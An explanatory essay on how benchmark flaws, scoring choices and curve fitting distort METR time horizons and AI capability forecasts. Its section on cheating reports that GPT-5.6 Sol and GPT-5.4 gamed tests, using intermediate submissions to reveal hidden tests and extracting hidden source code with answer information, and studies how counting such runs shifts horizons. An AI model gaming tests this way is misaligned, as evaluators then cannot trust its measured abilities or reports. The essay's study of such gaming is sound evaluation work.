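SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests decide whether it works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after trying to repair defects in the original benchmark, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to another benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* summarises the two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

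Leaked problems raise scores and bad tests lower them, but the two errors don't simply cancel. Suppose the tests wrongly reject correct fixes on a share $f$ of the problems, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. A system that can solve a share $s$ of the problems then scores $(1-f)s$. If $f$ is 10%, no system should score above 90%. A model that scores 95% has probably memorised details of the expected fixes, because a correct fix it worked out itself would fail on the faulty problems. The same faulty tests lower the score by $fs$, which grows as models improve, so progress looks slower than it is.

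Scoring errors can shift a time horizon in a surprising direction. When METR tried marking all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as passes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The fitted curve had been shallow partly because of a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Wrongly marking a few attempts at easy tasks as failures would therefore lengthen the headline 50% horizon.

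### Cheating by the model

Some models pass tasks by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. METR's standard method counts confirmed cheating as failure.

GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. The model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when these runs counted as failures, but exceeded 16 hours, the upper limit of the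 range in which METR trusts its suite, when they counted as successes.

The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, depends on how cheating is counted. gentic.news, relaying an observer's posted results, reports 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The gap is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress at the current pace. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was either far behind it or slightly ahead, depending on which score is used.

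No available way of scoring a run in which the model cheated is neutral. Counting the run as a failure can underrate the model, since it might have solved the task anyway. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Dropping the run could leave a set of tasks that is too easy, since models may cheat most where the legitimate route is hardest. All three methods also depend on reviewers noticing the cheating.

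### Tasks that are easy to check

METR's evaluation of a single model takes about a thousand runs. Expert graders would cost far more than an automatic scorer and would sometimes disagree, so the suite contains only tasks that a program can check. The 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon acknowledged, in a passage that Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring constrains the form of the answer and leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The tasks also seldom penalise a single mistake, and they take place in environments that don't change until the AI acts. On the messier half of the tasks, no system at the time passed more than 30%. In later work, METR found that performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm.

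The same property makes a task useful for training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, works best when a program can tell success from failure. AI companies have used it heavily for programming and mathematics, so the tasks easiest to test are also the ones on which models improve fastest. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Another benchmark, WeirdML V2, did not show this acceleration, though it has too little early data to rule one out.

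METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. There is therefore good evidence of a gap between the two kinds of task. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, but nobody knows whether the gap is widening or closing, and a forecaster needs to know that more than its present size.

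### When a bias changes the trend

Let $\hat h$ be the measured horizon, $h$ the true one, and $b$ the bias in doublings, so that

$$\log_2 \hat h(t) = \log_2 h(t) + b(t)$$

A constant $b$ leaves the slope alone, like the shared error in human times. If $b$ grows by $g$ doublings a year, the measured trend contains the true growth plus $g$. Writing $D$ for the true doubling time in months and $\hat D$ for the measured one, the number of doublings per year is

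$$\frac{12}{\hat D} = \frac{12}{D} + g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{12}{12/\hat D - g}$$

A measured doubling time of 4 months means three doublings a year. If one of them comes from a growing bias, only two are real, and the true doubling time is 6 months. Testing more models, or using more tasks of the same kind, would make the 4-month estimate more precise without removing the bias.

With METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, the same bias gives a true doubling time of 5.1 months. If the true horizon is now 27 hours, reaching a working month of 167 hours then takes 13.5 months instead of 9.5. If the bias has already been building up for a year, the true horizon is half as long and the wait is almost 19 months, which moves the date from September 2027 to June 2028. The *measured* horizon would still reach 167 hours on schedule, so the chart would not show the error. Unlike the delay from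 a constant bias, this delay increases with the distance to the threshold.

A bias that grows by one doubling a year seems plausible for a single year, but probably not for six. The measured cases are about the right size for one year. Removing Opus 4.6's public tasks lowers its horizon by 0.7 doublings, which would count as bias if the drop were due to contamination, and the treatment of GPT-5.4's cheating makes a difference of 1.2 doublings. Over six years, a bias growing this fast would have inflated horizons 64-fold, and someone would probably have noticed. Bias can distort growth estimates more over short periods. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon on all tasks was 2.2 times as long, which implies a doubling time of about two months. On private tasks alone, the doubling time is nearly six months, assuming that Opus 4.5's horizon stays roughly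 the same without the public ones. Five optimisation problems account for most of that difference.

Task selection seems the most likely source of a growing bias, at least in forecasts about work in general. If companies keep training models on checkable tasks, and the skills carry over only partly to other work, the gap between test scores and performance on that other work will widen each year. Exposure to test tasks and cheating could also increase, but evaluators can address these problems by writing new tasks and inspecting runs.

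### Priors and bounds on the bias

A forecaster who suspects a bias can include it in the stated range. One way is to give the bias a prior distribution. Suppose that the forecaster's beliefs about $b$ are roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ (in doublings), and that the sampling error of the measured log horizon has standard deviation $s$. If the two errors are independent, and the forecaster has no other information about the true horizon, its 95% credible interval is

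$$\log_2 \hat h - \mu \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}$$

More tasks reduce $s$ but not $\tau$, so each side of the interval is always at least $1.96\,\tau$ wide.

METR's sampling intervals often span a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. If a prior centred on zero puts the bias within a factor of two with 95% probability, the combined interval extends $\sqrt{1+1} = 1.41$ doublings each way, a factor of 2.7. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the sampling part, but the combined factor would fall only to 2.2.

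The weakness of this method is that the data never correct the prior. The measurements depend only on the sum of $\log_2 h$ and $b$, so they can't separate skill from bias in a high score. Two forecasters with different priors will still disagree after another thousand tasks. Measuring the same system in two ways helps, for instance with and without public tasks, or in two harnesses. Such comparisons give the prior some basis in evidence, although the two measurements may differ in more than one respect, as they do for Opus 4.6.

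The other remedy is a worst-case bound, which requires only the smallest and largest believable bias, not how likely the values in between are. For cheating, the bounds on a success rate can be read from the results. If a model passes 50% of its runs legitimately and cheats on another 10%, its success rate without cheating would have been between 50% and 60%, provided that the reviewers caught every case. The corresponding range for GPT-5.4's time horizon is 5.7 to 13 hours before sampling error, though it isn't a strict bound, because extra passes on short tasks can lower a fitted horizon. If a growing bias adds between zero and one doubling a year to the measured trend, a measured doubling time of 4 months implies a true one of 4 to 6 months.

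Bounds on bias give a wider range than priors because they add directly. Combining one doubling of sampling error with one doubling of possible bias gives two doublings each way, a factor of 4 instead of the 2.7 from the prior. In the working-month forecast, that is an error of 7.2 months each way instead of 5.1. The difference grows with the number of biases. If each of the five confounders could shift the horizon by up to a factor of two, the worst case is a factor of 32, which is too wide for most purposes. Five independent priors of the same size combine to a factor of only 4.7. That narrower range depends on the biases being unrelated, and they may well not be. Heavy training on checkable tasks could both widen the gap between performance on those tasks and on other work, and teach models to exploit the scorer.

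## Structural uncertainty in turning test results into a capability score

Even with the right tasks, exact human times and a flawless scorer, an evaluator needs a statistical model to turn passes and failures into a time horizon, and several reasonable models give different horizons. In METR's March note, Alexander Barry tries eleven alternatives to the standard logistic fit on the same data. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizons differ by a factor of about 1.5 at a 50% success rate and about 2 at 80%.

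### How easy tasks bend the curve

The logistic curve has thin tails. As tasks get shorter, its predicted success rate approaches 100% so quickly that AI systems should almost never fail very easy tasks, but they sometimes do. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, puts Opus 4.6's success rate at 98% on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes.

These few failures have a large effect because METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as passes, the slope of the curve rose from about 0.6 to 0.95 and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A failure on a one-minute task has roughly a 1-in-50 chance under the shallow curve and a 1-in-400 chance under the steep one. Each such failure therefore favors the shallow curve by a factor of about eight, and a handful can outweigh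 the results on longer tasks.

The two curves cross at a task length of about five and a half hours, where both predict a success rate of roughly 60%. The steep curve is higher on shorter tasks and lower on longer ones, so it gives a longer 80% horizon and a shorter 50% horizon. Results on very long tasks would show which curve is more accurate there, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The edit substantially shortened the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the system whose horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

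### A mistake that flattened every curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's published horizons contained an error that worked in a similar way. For each system, its code maximised

$$C\sum_i w_i\big[S_i\log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] - \beta^2$$

where $S_i$ is the share of runs that the system passed on task $i$, $p_i$ is the share the curve predicts, and $w_i$ is the family weight. The last term is a *regularization* penalty, which pulls the slope $\beta$ towards zero. Statisticians use such penalties to stop scarce data from producing extreme estimates. But a slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success, so there was little reason to pull the estimates that way. The constant $C$ sets how much the data count against the penalty. METR's value of 10 made all the curves slightly too shallow.

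Flattening a curve tilts it around a point in the middle of the data. This moves a system's 50% point away from that pivot, toward longer tasks for strong systems, which pass most of the suite, and toward shorter tasks for weak ones. The mistake therefore made progress look a little faster than it was. Correcting it lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to just over a month of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and generally raised 80% horizons. METR left the penalty in its code but made it negligible by setting $C$ to 100,000.

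### Eleven other ways to fit the data

Barry's simplest alternative keeps the logistic curve but gives all systems the same slope, so a few odd failures can't flatten one system's curve. Another adds a *reliability ceiling* by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995. Some research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. A variant of the ceiling also allows for correlation between runs on the same task.

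Other alternatives replace the logistic curve with one that has thicker tails. The Cauchy curve is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan(x)$, where $x$ is the input to the logistic formula. At $x = 4$, the logistic curve predicts a failure rate of 1.8% and the Cauchy curve 7.8%, so an occasional failure on an easy task is more likely under the Cauchy curve. Barry also tried minimising the squared error instead of maximising the likelihood. If a system fails a task, a curve that predicted 99.9% success has almost the same squared error as one that predicted 99%, but only a tenth of the likelihood.

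The remaining methods assume no formula for the curve. They include a rolling average over tasks of similar length and an *isotonic* fit, which only requires that the success rate never rise as tasks get longer.

The table shows Opus 4.6's horizons under four of the curves, before and after METR's correction for noisy human times. METR reports the corrected horizons and the percentage changes, and the uncorrected horizons are calculated from these.

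| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (standard) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

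The shared slope changes the uncorrected horizons most, and it also predicts best. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted a system's curve without it, and predicted the system's results on the missing family. The shared slope did best on both squared error and likelihood, although several other methods came close. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison between shared and separate slopes with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better on 11.

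This is good evidence that the separate slopes mostly capture noise. It is weaker evidence that 8.4 hours is the right figure for Opus 4.6, because the test averages over all systems and task lengths, and few tasks are as long as that system's horizon. Correcting for noisy human times removes most of the disagreement between the four curves, narrowing the range of 50% horizons from 8.4–12 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours.

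### Success one step at a time

The logistic curve is convenient, but it doesn't come from any account of how a system fails at a long task. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute starts from such an account. He splits a task into $n$ steps that must all go well enough. If $\pi_k$ is the chance of getting step $k$ right after getting the earlier steps right, the chance of passing the task is

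$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_k = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k\Big), \qquad s_k = -\log \pi_k$$

If every step is equally risky, the sum grows in proportion to task length, and the 80% horizon is about a third ($\log 0.8/\log 0.5$) of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is only a tenth. The formula can match that ratio if the sum grows roughly with the square root of task length, which gives a version of the Weibull curve in the table.

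Slower growth could mean that systems become more reliable as they get further into a task. It could also occur because some tasks carry a much higher risk per step than others. The average success rate would then fall quickly at first and slowly later, even though the success rate on each individual task doesn't follow that pattern.

Ududec found a pattern in the errors of METR's logistic curve, where groups of AI systems did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. His step-by-step model removed this pattern, but a similar one among the tasks remained. Some tasks therefore share something that neither the time humans take on them nor his model explains.

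### A typical task or a random one

Each curve in METR's note gives a single success rate for tasks of a given length, although such tasks can differ greatly. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passes about a third every time, fails about a third every time and has mixed results on the rest.

*Item response theory* deals with this by giving each task its own difficulty. Educational testers have used such models since the 1960s to compare students without letting the result depend on which questions happened to be on the exam. Jonas Moss applied one to METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. In simplified notation, the chance that system $i$ passes task $j$ is

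$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad b_j = c + k\log t_j + e_j$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's ability and $b_j$ the task's difficulty. The *discrimination* $a_j$ measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty depends on the human time $t_j$, plus a random term $e_j$ that makes some tasks harder or easier than usual for their length. METR's curve has no random term, and its slope varies by system instead of by task.

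When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an "80% horizon" can mean two things. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of eight hours, with a slope of 2, on tasks of average difficulty. At every length, a third of the tasks are average, a third are as hard as average tasks eight times longer, and a third are as easy as average tasks eight times shorter. The 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty is then four hours. But at that length, the system's chance of success is 99.6% on an easy task, 80% on an average one and 6% on a hard one, so its chance on a random task is 62%. The length at which it passes 80% of random tasks is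 about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon is eight hours whether it is defined on tasks of average difficulty or on random tasks, because the easy and hard tasks balance out at that length.

Moss estimated that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes. He concluded that METR was in effect reporting the typical horizon, and that this overstated what systems can do at 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten. The marginal figure is the relevant one for anyone who gives an AI a task without knowing how hard it is.

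Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original paper, replied that METR's number is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, without averaging difficulty at each length. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length therefore make the curve shallower, which already lowers the 80% horizon. For the most capable system in Moss's analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, between Moss's typical horizon of 110 minutes and marginal horizon of 5 minutes.

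Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right target, but his Bayesian model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from the tasks without human timings. Moss had used those tasks to measure how much difficulty varies, so errors in the experts' time estimates would have looked like real differences between tasks.

Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR reports the typical horizon. He still thought that its figure is neither typical nor marginal, because METR never averages over the task difficulties. He also said that estimates at 80% depend heavily on the analyst's prior. The exchange did not establish the correct value. Moss's estimate of 5 minutes is about an eighth of METR's figure, and Barry's model gives roughly double METR's figure, so estimates of the marginal horizon differ by a factor of more than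 15. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap is over 14 months of progress.

### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

METR's curve and Moss's model both assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty on average. Nguyen and Fithian drop this assumption. Their simpler model gives the log odds of success as

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

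where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI system $j$ and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The function $f$ is a *spline*, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. It can never decrease, and it is the same for all systems. Fitted to METR's data, it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

A system's 50% horizon is the length at which $f$ equals $\alpha_j/\beta$, so where $f$ is nearly flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. If $f$ rose only a fifth as steeply there as elsewhere, an improvement that would normally double the horizon would double it five times. Nguyen and Fithian therefore consider the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A small error in measured ability likewise becomes a large error in the horizon.

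The simpler model and the two statisticians' hierarchical model use the same kind of spline, and both predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on every measure the statisticians report. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and a few of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the three fitted curves are nearly the same. The flat region therefore matters for the history of the trend but hardly affects estimates of the latest horizons.

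Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their hierarchical model. After rescaling, the abilities matched the logarithms of the horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), better than the spline-based horizons did. The model estimates a system's ability from its performance on the whole suite, so a flat stretch in one region barely changes the estimate. METR's numbers may therefore be more accurate as scores of general ability on these tasks than as task lengths in human time.

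### Does human time measure difficulty?

A measure has *construct validity* if it captures what its users want it to capture. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian reduce this to five questions:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work of interest?
2. Are one ability number per system and one difficulty number per task enough?
3. Does human time have a clear meaning that is the same across tasks, and do the evaluators measure it well?
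4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI?
5. Do equal multiples of the horizon mean equal gains?

They test only whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty, and whether equal multiples of that time mean equal gains in capability. They assume favourable answers to the other questions. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well across the full range of task lengths, but poorly among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. The patterns Ududec found in the errors give reason to doubt that one number per system and one per task are enough.

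Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's follow-up work on video understanding, where tasks that took people longer were not much harder for AI. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An analyst can still fit a curve when the relationship is weak and read off a 50% horizon, but a longer horizon is then little help in predicting which tasks the system can do. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that some other property of the task may work better than human time.

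The relationship may also not hold for longer software tasks. The function $f$ could flatten again beyond 30 hours, so that horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, or it could steepen, so that even large gains in ability extend horizons only slightly. A straight-line model would not reveal either change.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids human time altogether. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each AI system $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The expected score is

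$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(a_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

This is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Few systems have been tested on every benchmark, so the method uses systems tested on more than one to link the benchmarks. Suppose that system A scores 75% on an old benchmark, system C scores 50% on a new one, and only system B has been tested on both, scoring 90% on the old and 25% on the new. If both slopes are 1, the logistic formula puts A 1.1 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and B 2.2 units above it, so B is 1.1 units ahead of A. It puts B 1.1 units below the new benchmark's difficulty and C exactly at it, so C is 1.1 units ahead of B. C is therefore 2.2 units ahead of A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

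The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Scores have no upper limit. A score means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This equal spacing depends on the logistic formula, just as the equal doublings in METR's chart depend on assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time. Another formula could fit the test results about as well but space the systems differently.

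*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing between scores can matter. Zhu estimated the quality of AI systems from benchmark results in a similar way and used the estimates to track the price of AI at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the systems, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year. This problem therefore matters to forecasters who extend a trend, though not to those who only need to know which system is ahead.

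A single index also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI warns that a specialised system may score low despite being very capable in its own field. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, a LessWrong post that adds human results to the data, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It therefore estimates four abilities for each system instead of one. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) gives the index better-justified uncertainty ranges, but the method still assumes that one number per system is enough.

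Epoch AI's index pools 41 benchmarks, so it depends less on one suite of software tasks than METR's time horizon does, but nobody can infer from a score of 160 what a system could do in a working day. METR's unit is easy to understand, so people are more likely to take it literally.

### What survives a change of model

The doubling time hardly depends on the choice of curve. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a personal project page, gives a doubling time of 121 days for 50% horizons with METR's logistic curve and 130 days with an isotonic fit. For 80% horizons, the doubling times are 121 and 111 days. Moss's model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. The horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a 1.5-fold difference in the final horizon, which is 0.6 of a doubling, has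 little effect on the doubling time.

The ranking of the systems is also fairly secure. If all systems share the same slope and the same conversion from human time to difficulty, and difficulty always rises with human time, then a system with greater ability always has a longer horizon, whatever the shape of the conversion. If the analyst allows separate slopes, systems with similar scores can change places.

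The level of the horizon is less certain. Using a shared slope instead of separate ones lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 to 8.4 hours, which delays the date when the horizon is forecast to cross a given threshold by about two months if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. Most of METR's alternatives give estimates inside the existing 95% interval, but only because a shortage of tasks had already made that interval very wide. For the 80%-success horizon, replacing METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 with Moss's would delay the forecast crossing date by 11 months.

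Whether progress is exponential depends on the unit. The ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian estimate rise in step with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the same passes and failures give exponential growth in hours and roughly linear growth in ability. A forecaster can extrapolate either trend, but needs evidence from outside the test to judge which one real-world effects will follow.

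## Structural uncertainty in the trend over time

Early in 2026, four differently shaped growth curves fitted METR's task results about equally well. Three of them put the mean date for reaching a 125-year time horizon between December 2029 and July 2032, and the fourth almost never reached it.

The comparison comes from Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. His model relates each system's ability to its release date through a curve the analyst chooses. Ability behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve means faster-than-exponential growth, a power law allows growth either faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve is an S-shape with a ceiling.

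| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 95% credible interval | 125-year horizon | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
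| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

Moss appears to use a calendar month of about 730 hours, rather than METR's month of 167 working hours. With METR's month, his linear trend and its 4.3-month doubling time would put the horizon at the end of 2025 below one hour, although METR had already measured a horizon of almost five hours by then.

The linear and quadratic trends are 10 months apart at the one-month threshold and 31 months apart at the 125-year threshold. The credible intervals don't account for this gap, because each is conditional on its own curve being right. The linear trend's interval for the 125-year threshold starts in June 2031, a year after the power law's mean date.

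Moss compared the fits by leaving out results and checking how well each model predicted them. The scores differed by at most about 6 points. These scores are weak evidence about the future, because a model can predict a left-out result largely from the same system's results on other tasks, whatever the shape of the trend. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that horizons going back to 2019 would probably favour the linear trend or a power law close to it. When Moss added the older systems, the scores differed even less, by at most 3 points, and all four smooth curves fit poorly around a visible kink in 2024.

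The power law could have bent towards slower-than-exponential growth, but the data counted against this. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and his estimate of that date hardly moved from his prior.

### How a small bend becomes a large gap

Let $y$ be the logarithm of the horizon to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling. Suppose that the true path has a slight bend, $y = a + bt + ct^2$, and that an analyst with data over a period of length $T$ fits a straight line instead. The closest line misses the true path by at most $cT^2/8$ within the period. At a time $s$ after the data end, the gap is

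$$c\left(s + \frac{T}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{cT^2}{8}$$

If the analyst forecasts as far ahead as the data reach back, so that $s = T$, the gap is 17 times the largest error inside the data. A bend that changes past horizons by no more than 19%, a quarter of a doubling, would then change the horizon at the forecast date by 4.25 doublings, or a factor of 19. Nobody could detect a 19% error from one or two systems, because the 95% intervals on their horizons typically extend a factor of two each way.

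The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 doesn't show which trend is right either. Moss's mean dates imply a horizon of about 20 hours in that month under the linear trend. Under the quadratic trend, they imply a little over 40 hours, if that trend also started from about four hours at the end of 2025.

### The argument from an infinite horizon

The main theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth follows from the definition of the horizon. An AI that passed more than half of the tasks at every length would never fall to a 50% success rate, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant pace is always finite, so if such an AI ever arrives, the doubling time must have shortened at some stage. METR calls this a good argument in its note on limitations.

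The argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Horizons could double steadily until they reached a century and only then accelerate. The exponential forecast would then be right for every threshold that matters soon.

Critics also doubt the premise. Suppose that a system makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate $r$ for each hour of human task time. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-rt}$, and its 50% horizon is

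$$h = \frac{\log 2}{r}$$

A constant failure rate of 1% an hour gives a 50% time horizon of 69 hours, and 0.1% gives 693 hours. The horizon is finite as long as the rate stays above zero, and if engineers halve the rate at regular intervals, the horizon's growth is exactly exponential. A defender of infinite horizons can answer that people also make mistakes on long projects but usually notice and repair them. If an AI did this so well that its total risk of failure levelled off below 50%, it could have an infinite horizon without being perfect.

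The future trend therefore depends heavily on why systems fail at long tasks. If they lack some skill that long tasks require, acquiring it could suddenly enable them to complete tasks of any length. If they can do each part but occasionally make mistakes, there is less reason to expect a sudden rise in the time horizon. METR's longer tasks generally involve both harder steps and more of them, so the horizon alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

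Progress may also accelerate because AI systems are helping to build their successors. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the measurement on Anthropic's capability index and adds that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

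Lifland and colleagues translate the estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their model already included this kind of feedback, but less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They examined several explanations for the error and reached no strong conclusion. The feedback seems to be real, but modelling it hasn't yet made its timing predictable.

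### When each doubling takes d times as long

Forecasters can express the range from slowing to explosive growth with one number, $d$ (written $g$ earlier). Each doubling takes $d$ times as long as the one before. The table gives the waits when the first doubling takes four months.

| Number of doublings | $d = 0.9$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |
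| 10 | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 15 | 32 months | 60 months | 127 months |

Ten doublings would take the horizon from 27 hours to nearly 14 working years. Counting from November 2026, that would happen in January 2029, March 2030 or March 2032. With $d = 0.9$, all further doublings would take a total of 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in March 2030, when the exponential trend would complete its tenth doubling.

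The data hardly constrain $d$, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. METR's horizons doubled about seven and a half times in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those two endpoints fit a constant doubling time of 4.7 months, but they also fit $d = 0.9$, with a first doubling of 6.4 months and a last one of about three. When the two curves are shifted as close together as possible, they never differ by more than about 30%. A dozen systems together can reveal a smaller bend than one system can, but a change in the task suite can produce or remove a bend of this size.

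The choice between 0.9 and 1.1 therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's prior. A narrow range of forecast dates calculated with $d$ fixed at 1 leaves out much of the uncertainty.

Accelerating growth makes forecasts less sensitive to errors in the current level. In Moss's linear trend, switching from the typical 80% horizon to the much shorter marginal one delays the 125-year crossing by 20 months. In the quadratic trend, the same switch delays it by 10 months, because the extra doublings happen when each one takes less time.

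### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the data supported a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 systems that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

$$h(t) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$$

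Here $t$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. A sigmoid looks exponential at first, then nearly straight, and then flattens. The *inflection point*, where the curve stops getting steeper, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid in its original paper but put the inflection point far in the future.

A curve fit alone gives no reason for growth to stop, so Ge and colleagues added an account of how it came about. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a multiplier for *reasoning*, the step-by-step thinking that companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

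$$h(t) = \gamma_1\,B(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2 R(t)\big)$$

$B$ and $R$ are each a sigmoid, and $R$ applies only to systems that reason. On this account, base ability grew quickly as companies enlarged models and training data, then slowed as enlarging them further became too expensive, and reasoning arrived just in time to keep the total rising. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

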